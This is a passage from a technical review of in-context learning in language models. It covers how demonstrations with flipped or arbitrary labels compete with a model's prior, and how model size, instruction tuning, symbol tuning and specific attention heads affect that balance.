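The models gave more weight to the mapping that the later demonstrations followed. This differs from repeating the most recent label, because both halves of the prompt use the same two words and only their assignment changes. When a flipped-label test flips only some of the labels, the results therefore depend on where the flipped ones fall, which adds noise to the scores.

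### A formula for the weight of evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea of accumulating evidence into a formula. They compare two hypotheses, which in a flipped-label test are that the prompt uses the flipped mapping and that it uses the natural one. The derivation has three steps:

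1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the flipped mapping after the demonstrations equal the log-odds before them plus a term for how much better the flipped mapping explains the labels.
2. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of support for each label that contradicts it. If all $N$ labels are flipped, the flipped mapping loses nothing and the natural one loses the same amount $N$ times, so the evidence grows in proportion to $N$.
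3. Earlier work had found that language models improve more slowly with each further example, following a power law. The researchers therefore discount the evidence by a factor proportional to $N^{-a}$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1.

The result is

$$\text{log-odds of following} = b + g\,N^{1-a}$$

The term $b$ is the prior, and it is negative when the model starts out favouring the natural label. The weight $g$ sets how strongly the demonstrations count, and $a$ sets how quickly the benefit of additional ones shrinks. With $a = 0$, the hundredth demonstration adds as much as the first. (The full formula has another term for activation steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal state to push its behaviour in some direction. Without steering, that term is zero.)

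Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the model is equally likely to follow either mapping:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{g}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

Probability is an S-shaped function of the log-odds, so the model's behaviour should barely change at first, then shift quickly around $N^*$, then flatten near 100%.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mostly on questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", with demonstrations that answered as, for example, a person with psychopathic traits would. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on financial sentiment with the three labels rotated. The fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour on data not used for fitting. They report that the model needed substantially more demonstrations to start following the rotated labels than to adopt a personality, for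 which up to 128 were enough. So a tuned model of 8 billion parameters learns to follow labels that contradict its prior, but it needs many demonstrations.

The correlation is weaker support for the curve over $N$ than it looks. Each experiment combined 25 prompt lengths with 29 steering strengths, and the researchers held out some steering strengths at a time, so they always fitted the formula on data from every prompt length. The test showed that steering and demonstrations add up as predicted, but not that a curve fitted on short prompts can predict results for long ones. The researchers also averaged over 100 prompts at each setting, so the formula describes the model's average behaviour and may not fit individual inputs.

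Llama-3.1-70B, tested only on the personality questions, began to match the demonstrations after a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. The same formula also fitted the larger model, with a correlation of 0.98.

### Two models at 32 demonstrations

A made-up example shows how a test at one length can mislead. Two models have the same prior, $b = -4$, so without demonstrations each follows the flipped mapping about 2% of the time. Both have $a = 0.5$, so evidence grows with the square root of $N$. They differ only in the weight of a demonstration, $g = 1$ for model A and $g = 0.5$ for model B.

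| Demonstrations | Model A follows | Model B follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 8 | 24% | 7% |
| 16 | 50% | 12% |
| 32 | 84% | 24% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% |
| 128 | over 99% | 84% |

Model A reaches a 50% follow rate at 16 demonstrations and model B at 64. An experimenter who tested both at 32, the number Wei, Wei and colleagues used, would find follow rates of 84% and 24% and might conclude that A can override its prior and B cannot. At 8 demonstrations neither model would seem able to override its prior, and at 128 both would. The gap between their follow rates is widest between 8 and 128 demonstrations.

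Halving $g$ quadrupled the number of demonstrations needed to reach the crossing point, and the size of this increase depends on the discount. If every demonstration counted equally ($a = 0$), the models would cross at 4 and 8 demonstrations. With $a = 0.8$, they would cross at 1,024 and 32,768, both too many to fit in a LLaMA-2 prompt. A modest difference between two models can therefore make it look as if one has an ability that the other lacks.

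### Where the formula doesn't fit

If $g$ is above zero and $a$ is below 1, the log-odds in the formula keep growing, and every model eventually follows the flipped labels with near certainty. The curves of Kossen and colleagues level off before reaching near certainty. The formula can be reconciled with these curves over a limited range. With $b = -4$, $g = 1$ and $a = 0.8$, the follow rate rises only from 16% at 70 demonstrations to 21% at 140, which would look flat on a noisy graph. But LLaMA-2 70B had already adopted the flipped mapping on film reviews, and its curve had stopped improving while its predictions were still somewhat uncertain. The formula has no term for such a ceiling.

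The effect of order conflicts more clearly with the formula. In the formula's derivation, a natural demonstration cancels a flipped one, so a prompt with equal numbers of each should bring the model back to its prior in any order. Kossen and colleagues found that the order mattered.

The extra weight on recent demonstrations might itself produce a ceiling. Suppose each demonstration counts 5% less than the one after it. The total weight then can't exceed that of 20 fully counted demonstrations, however long the prompt. If that isn't enough to outweigh a model's prior, the model will never follow the flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues did not fit a model with this weighting, so this is only one possible explanation.

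Gao and Gao found a mechanism that would have a similar effect. In the models they studied, about ninety attention heads in the upper layers attend from the test input to the labels of demonstrations of the same class and copy them. Each head gives those matching labels a roughly fixed total amount of attention, so each label gets less when there are more of them. Constants measured on prompts with twelve demonstrations in all predicted how the heads behaved with one demonstration per class, but failed on longer prompts. Other heads suppress the last label in the prompt. Removing those heads nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label, but left it biased towards the last one.

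Almost all of these measurements come from prompts with at most twelve demonstrations. They give a reason to expect diminishing returns from adding more, but they don't show how large the gap would be with 140.

Falcon 7B, a small model, still followed the flipped labels on at most about half of the film reviews after 67 demonstrations. It may have been learning slowly, in which case a longer prompt would eventually have changed its answers, or it may have reached a ceiling, in which case it can't override its prior. The experiment could not continue because Falcon accepts only about 2,000 tokens. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) describes a similar difficulty on a task of judging whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, where in-context learning alone "struggles severely" once the answers "yes" and "no" are swapped. Newer models accept prompts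 dozens of times longer than Falcon's, so experimenters could now extend these curves to thousands of demonstrations.

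## How training and fine-tuning change the result

LLaMA 7B and Falcon 7B are the same size but responded very differently to about the same number of flipped demonstrations, so the difference must come from their design or training. Training may also explain part of the gap that Wei, Wei and colleagues attributed to size.

### What else differed between the models

Wei, Wei and colleagues had to assume an order of size for the InstructGPT and Codex models, because it can't be determined from their names. For example, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 could be the same size, in which case training would explain any difference between them. The GPT-3 results don't show whether size matters either, since none of those models overrode its prior and the researchers classed them all as small.

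PaLM was the only family in the study where size varied and training stayed the same. Its larger base models followed flipped labels more, so size does seem to have an effect, and later comparisons within the Llama and Qwen3 families show the same pattern. But the researchers also wrote that the trend was strongest among the InstructGPT models, whose sizes are not known outside OpenAI, and weaker in Codex and PaLM.

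The missing factor may be the amount of text a model has processed. The symbol tuning paper by Wei, Hou and colleagues allows a rough test because it includes two versions of PaLM-62B, one that had processed 780 billion tokens and one that had processed 1.3 trillion. The extra text made little difference. After instruction tuning, the longer-trained version had a follow rate of 27.3% on flipped labels, against 23.8% for the other, and their scores on unrelated labels were within a point of each other. However, the longer-trained version also had 60,000 steps of instruction tuning instead of 40,000. Instruction tuning lowers the follow rate, so the additional steps could hide a larger difference between the base models.

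### Instruction tuning

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after further training on about 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions, some of them with demonstrations. The answers in these tasks are ordinary words that fit the task. This training could teach a model to use demonstrations better or to rely more on the meaning of label words, and either would raise its scores on ordinary tests. Wei, Wei and colleagues compared PaLM and Flan-PaLM on unrelated and flipped labels to find out which had happened.

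On unrelated labels, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points on average over six datasets. This gain was nearly as large as the gain from using PaLM-62B, a model almost eight times larger. The effect varied a lot between datasets. On the film reviews of SST-2, tuning added 28 points and put Flan-PaLM-8B 2 points ahead of PaLM-62B. On SUBJ, where the task is to classify sentences as subjective or objective, tuning lowered the score by 23 points. Wei, Hou and colleagues later chose SUBJ as one of their test datasets because instruction tuning had not used it. Some of the gains on other datasets may therefore come from tuning on the same or similar data, rather than from a general improvement at learning labels.

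With flipped labels, however, each instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM model followed the examples less than the PaLM model of the same size on every dataset tested, and none overrode its prior. Wei, Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning makes models both learn mappings better and use their priors more, but that the effect on priors is stronger. They couldn't tell whether the tuned models relied more on the priors they already had or had acquired new ones.

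The accuracy figures from Krishna Kumar show a smaller effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Across eight tasks with eight demonstrations each, flipping the natural labels lowered accuracy by an average of about 32 points in the base model and about 26 in the instruction-tuned version. The base model lost more on five of the eight tasks. The gap was widest on hate speech, where the base model lost 41 points and the tuned version lost 13. The prompts also named the task, and a tuned model may give that instruction more weight, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the tuned version had a stronger prior.

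Instruction tuning doesn't always stop a model from following flipped labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, from a family of models trained to follow instructions, had a follow rate of 77.5%. OpenAI and Google used different tuning methods, and the kind or amount of tuning probably matters. *What Is Lost in Post-Training* (2026) describes a finding by Goyal and colleagues that, during instruction tuning, a model's reliance on information in the prompt that contradicts memorised facts first rises and then falls. If flipped labels work the same way, a lightly tuned model could follow them more than its base model does, and a heavily tuned one less. Nobody seems to have tested this with text-davinci-002, and OpenAI has not described the model's training in enough detail to check.

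Two recent papers suggest that the loss extends beyond label tests to steerability, meaning how readily a prompt moves a model away from its default answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current instruction-tuning methods reduce steerability compared with base models, although the tuned models still use demonstrations well on ordinary capability tests. *What Is Lost in Post-Training* reports that steerability falls further as the pressure of post-training increases. Tests on tuned models, the only kind most people use, can therefore underestimate what the base models could do.

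### Symbol tuning

If training on natural labels teaches a model to rely on the meaning of words, training on arbitrary labels might teach it to rely on the demonstrations. Wei, Hou and colleagues tested this idea with a method they called symbol tuning:

1. They took 22 public classification datasets, used at most 25,000 examples from each, and wrote prompts without any instructions.
2. In each prompt, they replaced the labels with symbols drawn at random from a set of about 30,000. The symbols were whole numbers, combinations of letters, or English words unrelated to the task. Every demonstration of a class got the same symbol.
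3. They put 2 to 10 demonstrations per class in the prompt and trained the model to give the right symbol for a new input.
4. They started from Flan-PaLM and trained the 8- and 62-billion-parameter models for 4,000 steps and the 540-billion-parameter model for 1,000. The original instruction tuning had taken 21,000 to 60,000 steps.

The symbols change from prompt to prompt, so a model can't memorise them. It has to read the mapping from the demonstrations.

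The researchers then tested the models on eleven datasets that neither round of tuning had used, with four demonstrations per class and symbols that did not appear in training. Each cell of the table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would give 42.4% accuracy.

| Flan-PaLM model | Natural labels, with instruction | Natural labels, no instruction | Symbols, with instruction | Symbols, no instruction |
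|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 62 billion, more text | 77.3 → 78.9 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 56.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 62.1 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

When the prompt had an instruction but no meaningful labels, symbol tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from guessing level to 58.2%, about the same as the 57.0% of the untuned 62-billion-parameter model. The test sets have only 50 to 100 inputs each, and the standard error of these averages is about 2 points, so the difference is too small to show that the smaller model did better. The tuned 62-billion-parameter model likewise performed about as well as the untuned 540-billion-parameter one.

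Larger models still scored higher after symbol tuning. In the same column, the three main models scored 58.2%, 71.4% and 80.0%, from smallest to largest. The spread was 22 points, compared with 28 before tuning. A few thousand training steps raised scores roughly as much as making a model eight or nine times larger, and models of every size improved.

The 8-billion-parameter model's gains came with a loss of accuracy on natural labels, which name the classes. The loss was 6.3 points when the prompt had an instruction and 7.3 when it did not. Without an instruction, the model did 17 points better with natural labels than with symbols before symbol tuning, but only 1.5 points better afterwards. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the small model overfitted and learned to treat every label as arbitrary. The larger models gained slightly on natural labels.

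### Symbol tuning and flipped labels

Symbol tuning included no flipped labels, so a test with flipped labels shows whether models that learned to use the demonstrations still do so when the labels contradict the prior. Wei, Hou and colleagues flipped the labels in the six of eleven test datasets that have two classes. As a control, they trained other copies of the models for the same number of additional steps on the old instruction-tuning data. The figures are follow rates.

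| Flan-PaLM model | Before | After more instruction tuning | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 26.5% | 26.3% | 53.0% |
| 62 billion | 23.8% | 24.2% | 57.5% |
| 62 billion, more text | 27.3% | 26.5% | 62.3% |
| 540 billion | 20.7% | 19.2% | 54.7% |

Follow rates rose by 26.5 to 35 points, and the control shows that the symbols caused the rise. But most of the models only got back to about chance. With a standard error of 2 to 3 points, the 8- and 540-billion-parameter models can't be told apart from guessing, while the two 62-billion-parameter models were probably somewhat above it. With natural labels and no instruction, the symbol-tuned 540-billion-parameter model was right 86% of the time on these six datasets, so perfect flipping would have produced a follow rate of about 86%. The actual rate was 54.7%. On average, symbol tuning cancelled the prior more than it overrode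 it, though it clearly overrode the prior on some datasets, including SUBJ. It brought the models back to about the level of the base PaLM models or slightly above.

The prompts held about eight demonstrations, a quarter as many as in the 2023 test, so more demonstrations might have raised the follow rates further.

Model size hardly mattered on this test. As size increased, the rate of following flipped labels fell slightly among the instruction-tuned models, and after symbol tuning it rose and then fell. Someone who tested only these models would not have concluded that this rate increases with model size.

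The researchers also tuned copies of the models on only one type of symbol. In the 8-billion-parameter model's results, learning unrelated labels and overriding a prior were separate abilities. These prompts with natural or unrelated labels contained no instructions.

| Symbols used in tuning | Unrelated labels, accuracy | Flipped labels, follow rate | Natural labels, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
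| none | 44.2% | 26.5% | 61.6% |
| whole numbers | 53.5% | 33.3% | 65.5% |
| letter combinations | 54.7% | 34.3% | 61.8% |
| words | 54.9% | 54.8% | 56.6% |

The model learned to use unrelated labels about equally well with all three types of symbol, but only words made a large difference on flipped labels. This makes sense because a number such as 4,719 means little, so a model can learn to use it as a label without learning to ignore anything. To use an English word as the label for an unrelated class, a model must learn to ignore the word's meaning, as it must with flipped labels. The last column shows that the small model also ignored the meaning of labels even when that meaning would have helped. The 62-billion-parameter models showed the same advantage for words on flipped labels without losing accuracy on natural ones.

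When the researchers assigned symbols to the demonstrations at random, so that there was no mapping to learn, symbol tuning brought no improvement on unrelated labels and sometimes made the models worse. When they mixed symbol-tuning data with ordinary instruction-tuning data, a 16% share was enough for most of the gains on unrelated labels, but the models kept following flipped labels more often as the share grew. Overriding a prior seems to take more of this training than learning an unrelated label.

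### Training on the demonstrations themselves

Symbol tuning prepares a model for tasks it was not trained on. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* instead studies the case where a user has one particular task and a few dozen labelled examples of it. The researchers built prompts from those examples, each with several demonstrations and a new input, and trained the model to give the answers. The model also received demonstrations at test time. The researchers compared this method with demonstrations alone and with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on single examples and uses no demonstrations.

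One of the paper's tests used Gemma-2 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, on the starting-point task with "yes" and "no" swapped. Demonstrations alone did badly, both kinds of fine-tuning did much better, and the combination did best. Telling the model in words that the answers were flipped, during training and at test time, improved both kinds of fine-tuning further. The paper shows these results only as curves, so it supports the ranking better than the size of any gap.

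With fewer than ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than the methods that used demonstrations, but only because its answers were close to random, which gives about 50% on a two-way task. The models with demonstrations scored lower because they solved the puzzle but gave the natural answer, which counts as wrong when the labels are flipped.

Training on the flipped answers therefore lets a 27-billion-parameter model learn a swap that it mostly fails to learn from a prompt. This suggests that the model is large enough to represent the flipped mapping, and that the difficulty is how much it relies on the demonstrations. But the test covers only one task and one model, and after this training the model is no longer doing purely in-context learning.

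Fine-tuning also let a small model outscore a larger one on tasks with natural labels. On the eleven datasets from the symbol-tuning paper, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model averaged 74.9% with demonstrations alone and 84.3% after training on prompts with demonstrations. The 27-billion-parameter model averaged 82.5% with demonstrations alone.

### Small transformers trained from scratch

Every model discussed so far first learned from a huge body of ordinary text, which makes it hard to say what in that text taught it to use demonstrations. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the same type of neural network as those models, from scratch on data whose properties they could control.

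The data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image for the model to label. In the basic set-up, each character kept the same number throughout training, so a model could succeed by memorising the labels in its weights. In some sequences, which the researchers called bursty, the ninth image's character also appeared three times among the first eight images, so the model could instead read the label from the sequence.

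To find out which strategy a model had learned, Chan and colleagues showed it four images each of two characters it had never seen. They assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters at random and asked the model to label another image. Memorised labels could not help, and guessing would score 50%.

The models learned to read labels from the sequence only when the training data had certain properties. More bursty sequences helped, and so did more characters, which made each one rarer. Giving a character several possible labels and choosing one at random for each sequence also helped, because memorising a single label no longer worked. The same changes made the models worse at memorising. Some models read labels from the sequence early in training but gradually shifted towards memorising.

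Language has several of these properties. Most words are rare, but a rare word that appears once in a document is likely to appear there again. Word frequencies also roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word is half as frequent as the most common one, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. When Chan and colleagues gave the characters Zipf-like frequencies, the same model could memorise the common characters and read the labels of unfamiliar ones from the sequence. Their models had done only one or the other when the characters were equally frequent.

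These networks were tiny. The main one had 12 layers and represented each item as a list of 64 numbers, compared with 12,288 in the largest GPT-3 model. Assuming the usual proportions, it had about 600,000 weights, not counting the part that processes the images. So a model does not need to be large to attach an arbitrary label to a new category, at least when the categories are simple and the training data favors this ability. The data was not enough by itself, since older recurrent networks with the same number of parameters never did better than chance on the same sequences.

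The experiment is weaker evidence that a model can override a prior. Chan and colleagues also tested the models on characters from the training set, replacing the labels they had learned with 0 and 1, and the scores were slightly higher than for new characters. But the scoring compared only the probabilities of 0 and 1, so a model could pass while still giving the memorised label the highest probability.

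In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice between strategies depends on the variety of tasks in training. In one of their three set-ups, each task is an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls. The model is given a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next. It can work out which training urn the draws came from and answer with that urn's proportions, or it can count the colours in the draws and predict from those counts. Only counting works well on a new urn. These strategies resemble task recognition and task learning, and the researchers draw much the same parallel.

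Small transformers trained on few urns learned to recognise them, and those trained on many learned to count. With an intermediate number, the models first counted and later switched to recognition. Wurgaft and colleagues described the balance with a formula for the log-odds that a model uses recognition instead of the general strategy:

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

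Here $N$ is the amount of training, not the number of demonstrations. $\Delta L$ is how much better recognition predicts the training data, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. The penalty grows with the number of urns, because a model that recognises urns has to store the proportions of each one. Longer training gives more weight to accuracy on the training data. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the models' behaviour. The formula resembles the one that Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues used for demonstrations in a prompt, where evidence accumulates at a diminishing rate and is weighed against a starting preference. In all three set-ups, the formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 or more with measurements of which strategy the models were closer to.

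The formula also predicts that doubling the number of tasks more than doubles the training needed before a model switches from the general strategy to recognition, and the measurements mostly matched this. With enough variety, the switch might never happen. Web text contains an enormous variety of tasks, which could help explain why even small language models trained on it can learn unrelated labels on easy tasks.

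Wurgaft and colleagues also varied network size by widening one type of layer. With the training data held fixed, wider networks switched to recognition more readily, relying more on the tasks they had memorised, and the fitted penalty for complexity fell as width grew. The PaLM models also shared their training data, but the larger ones relied more on the demonstrations. Size may have had opposite effects because the urn networks, whose layers were only a few hundred units wide, had a limited set of tasks that a wider network could store, whereas no language model could store every task in its training text. However, no one has yet trained language models of several sizes while also varying the mix of tasks.

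## Why size might matter: proposed explanations

Increasing size had opposite effects on the urn networks and the PaLM models, so explaining the size effect requires identifying what larger language models have more of besides weights. It also requires explaining why small models can learn unrelated labels on easy tasks but mostly follow their priors when the labels are flipped.

### A theory in which larger models use more features

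The most detailed mathematical account comes from Shi and colleagues, who also repeated the flipped-label test on Llama models. Their theory covers a much simpler problem than classifying text. Each input is a list of numbers, $x$, and each task has a hidden list of weights, $w$. The label is the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, sometimes with random noise added. The model is a single attention head in simplified, linear form. It sees $M$ demonstrations (the quantity written $N$ elsewhere in this report) and a new input $x_q$, and its best version predicts

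$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \,\left(x_i^{\top} U x_q\right)$$

The matrix $U$, learned in training, measures how similar two inputs are. The prediction is an average of the demonstrated labels, with more weight on labels whose inputs resemble the new one.

Shi and colleagues use the rank $r$ of $U$, the number of independent directions along which the head can compare inputs, to stand for the size of the model. They proved that the best matrix of rank $r$ keeps only the $r$ directions along which the inputs vary most. By analogy with text, they suggest that a strong direction might reflect words such as "positive" and "negative", and a weak one words such as "even" and "just". A larger model uses all the features that a smaller one uses, plus some weaker ones.

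The extra features have a cost. In a short prompt, a feature that has nothing to do with the labels will still correlate with them by accident, and a head that compares inputs on that feature will carry the accident into its prediction. Suppose a task depends only on the $r$ strongest features. Let $S$ be the variance of the true labels (the signal), $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise, $\lambda_i$ the variance of the inputs along direction $i$, and $n$ the number of examples in each training prompt. The mean squared error of a model of rank $r'$ then exceeds that of a smaller model of rank $r$ by

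$$\frac{S+\sigma^2}{M}\sum_{i=r+1}^{r'}\left(\frac{n\lambda_i}{(n+1)\lambda_i+\sum_j\lambda_j}\right)^2 \approx \frac{r'-r}{M}\,(S+\sigma^2)$$

The approximation holds when the training prompts are long, because each term in the sum is then close to 1. Every additional feature adds the same amount of error.

If a small model has $r = 4$, a large one has $r' = 12$, and the signal and the noise are both 1, the gap with 16 demonstrations is $(12-4)/16 \times (1+1) = 1.0$. The table shows both models' errors under the same approximation.

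| Demonstrations | Label noise | Error, small model | Error, large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1, so the large model does worse than that in the first row. Half of the gap remains when the labels contain no noise, because accidental correlations occur in any short prompt.

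The large model does better if the task depends on features that the small model lacks. If half of the signal lies outside the small model's four directions, its error with 128 noisy demonstrations rises to about 0.57, compared with 0.20 for the large model. The theory is therefore consistent with the usual pattern for partly wrong labels, in which larger models do better on clean prompts but their performance drops more when labels are corrupted.

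### Flipping every label in the theory

Flipping all the labels, however, reverses this model's prediction whatever the rank of $U$. The formula for $\hat{y}$ is linear in the labels, so replacing every $y_i$ with $-y_i$ turns the prediction into $-\hat{y}$. Unlike this model, small language models don't reverse their predictions when all the labels are flipped.

The model also has no prior preference between positive and negative labels. Shi and colleagues draw the task weights at random around zero, so without demonstrations the model predicts zero. If a random share $p$ of the labels have their sign flipped, the average prediction is multiplied by $1-2p$ at every rank, so it reaches zero when half are flipped. In the experiments, small language models still answered correctly with half the labels flipped, because they had a prior. In this theory, a fully flipped prompt contains no noise,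 since its labels fit the task with weights $-w$ exactly.

Rank is also a rough proxy for model size. In a transformer, the rank can't exceed the dimension of an attention head, which doesn't grow steadily with the number of parameters. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) lists this dimension for 12 models. It is 256 in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 128 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one, though the larger model has 1,024 heads and the smaller has 128.

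In Shi and colleagues' other theoretical model, size is the number of attention heads. Each input has $d$ hidden features, each either present (+1) or absent (−1), and the label is +1 if two particular features match and −1 if they differ. The pair can change from prompt to prompt. Most training prompts draw it from a small set of $k$ important features, and a few use other pairs. If $k$ is 2 and $d$ is 8, the best model with four heads handles only the important pair, while the best model with eight heads handles every pair and includes the smaller model's four heads. On a task that uses the important features, both models pick up the signal, but the smaller one picks up only half as much random variation from the prompt, measured by expected square. In general, the ratio of the smaller model's variation to the larger model's is $(\log_2 k + 1)/(\log_2 d + 1)$.

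Unlike the regression model, this model does not follow flipped labels. Its heads come in pairs with the same output weight and opposite attention matrices, so the output of a pair depends only on the absolute value of what it receives. Flipping every label changes the sign of that quantity and leaves the answer unchanged. The demonstrations show which two features matter, but the rule for combining them is fixed in the weights, which is close to task recognition. The regression model follows flipped labels at every size and this model does so at none, so neither has a size at which the behaviour changes.

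Shi and colleagues also looked for their mechanism in real models. They added an irrelevant sentence from a set of maths problems to a labelled film review, then measured attention between the label and each sentence in the last layer of Llama 2. Over 100 prompts, the 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both sentences. This fits the idea that larger models take in more of the prompt. But the measurement covers one layer in two models, and attention to a sentence doesn't establish that the sentence changed the answer. The experiment also tests distraction by irrelevant text, not whether the prompt can override a prior.

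By their own analysis, the gap between large and small models appears only if the training data contained noisy or unimportant features and the prompt also contains noise.

A related theory suggests that the number of features a model uses need not grow with its size. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed a similar regression problem, but let $r$ be the number of directions along which the tasks differ. Label noise then adds an error of about $\sigma\sqrt{r/M}$, whose square is the same $r\sigma^2/M$ as in the theory of Shi and colleagues. If a model used only those directions, making it larger would not increase the error from label noise.

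Tang and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3-8B suggests that real models are selective in this way. They corrupted prompts that demonstrated factual relations, then restored part of the model's internal state from an intact prompt. Restoring 68 to 73 of its 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, and restoring all the others recovered none. They ran these tests on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether a larger model uses more dimensions for the same task.

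### Learning only what the model can already recognise

A simpler explanation is that a model can attach a new label to a class only if it already computes whether an input belongs to that class. Min and colleagues went further and doubted that in-context learning could work where a model had not already captured the mapping itself. The results with "foo" and "bar" rule out that stronger view but are compatible with the weaker one.

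Gao and Gao have the most direct evidence. They tested whether a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state could tell two classes of input apart. It could for language, topic and sentiment, and the models could learn arbitrary labels for these. For other distinctions, such as odd versus even, the third letter of a word and rules about digits, it could not do so at any layer. The models never learned labels for those, however many demonstrations the prompt contained.

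To test whether the missing class was the obstacle, Gao and Gao added the direction that normally marks a class to the model's internal state on the odd-or-even task, both at the demonstrated labels and at the test input. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, while random directions had almost no effect. The model could apparently already match labels to classes but had lacked a class to match on. Still, 71% is far from perfect, and they describe the link between readable classes and learnable labels as a correlation.

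If this explanation is right, small models should be able to learn arbitrary labels for tasks whose classes they can recognise, and tasks that require more understanding should need larger models. This fits the results of Wei, Wei and colleagues, where models learned unrelated labels at a smaller size for film reviews than for hate speech or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It also fits the finding that, beyond the smallest models, size mattered much less when the category was a single token.

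However, these results don't test the explanation independently, because we infer that a task is hard for small models from the same kind of scores that the explanation is supposed to account for. A better test would use models of several sizes to find the size at which each class becomes readable from the model's internal representations, and check whether labels for that class become learnable at the same size. Gao and Gao did only part of this test, because they compared tasks in models of 3 to 4 billion parameters rather than across a wide range of sizes.

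The ability to recognise a review's class also doesn't explain how models handle flipped labels. The InstructGPT model text-curie-001 could clearly tell good reviews from bad, but it mostly failed to follow flipped labels. Better recognition of good reviews makes it easier for a model to attach "foo" to them, but it also strengthens the model's tendency to answer "positive".

### Separate heads for recognising and learning

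If different parts of a model perform task recognition and task learning, those parts might develop at different model sizes. Liu's patching experiments traced the effect of uniform labels to a few attention layers, and other researchers have tried to identify individual heads.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, scored every head by how it pushes the model's output. A recognition head pushes towards the label words in the prompt as a group, and a learning head pushes towards the right label and away from the wrong ones. The researchers then switched off the top 3% of each kind in Llama3-8B, using prompts with eight demonstrations from seven datasets:

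- Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the labels in the prompt fell from nearly 100% to about 20%.
- Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, while accuracy fell by about 30%. The model still chose among the right words but chose badly.

They tested this division between learning heads and recognition heads by altering the prompts. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstrations, which left no mapping to learn, removing the learning heads had little effect. Removing the recognition heads had little effect when they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols.

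Yang and colleagues use "task recognition" in a narrower sense than in the behavioural experiments. They mean identifying the set of possible labels, not falling back on a prior, so their recognition heads are not necessarily what makes small models resist flipped labels. The learning heads mostly attend to the test input instead of the demonstrated labels, so they might carry the prior. The scrambling test counts against this, because the test inputs and label words were intact. Removing heads that carried the prior should therefore still have lowered performance, unless scrambling had already reduced the model to guessing.

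The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, while the learning heads varied. This suggests that size could matter because a few general-purpose heads may be enough to recognise labels, but learning many kinds of mapping may take more specialised ones, and small models have few heads (48 in the smallest Pythia). Yang and colleagues tested six models of 3 to 34 billion parameters, but these came from several families and generations, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

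*Task Schema and Binding* (2025) offers a clue about the role of the prior. In its patching experiments, the type of answer transferred between prompts far more reliably than specific pairings did. Copying the activity of late layers from a prompt pairing names with foods into one pairing names with sports shifted the model's output towards foods in every trial. Copying a specific pairing, such as Tim with basketball, into a prompt that paired Tim with tennis changed the answer in only 62% of trials. Pairings were harder to transfer when the model's prior was strong. Flipped labels expose the same weakness, though in classifying text rather than recalling a pairing.

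Yin and Steinhardt studied two kinds of attention head across model sizes, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task shown in the demonstrations. To find function-vector heads, the researchers shuffled the demonstrated answers, replaced one head's output with its usual output on intact prompts, and measured how much this helped the model recover the right answer.

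They then removed heads of each kind and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally. The larger the model, the more the function-vector heads mattered. Above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads, as long as the best function-vector heads were kept. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, but none changed in the opposite direction.

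Larger models therefore seem to rely less on copying and more on an abstract code for the task. Such a code could help a model apply a mapping to inputs unlike the examples in the prompt. The smallest InstructGPT models failed to do this when the reviews came from a different collection. But Yin and Steinhardt used natural-language tasks that a model may well know from training, and they did not test flipped labels. A head that carries a code for a known task could be helping the model recognize that task rather than learn a new mapping.

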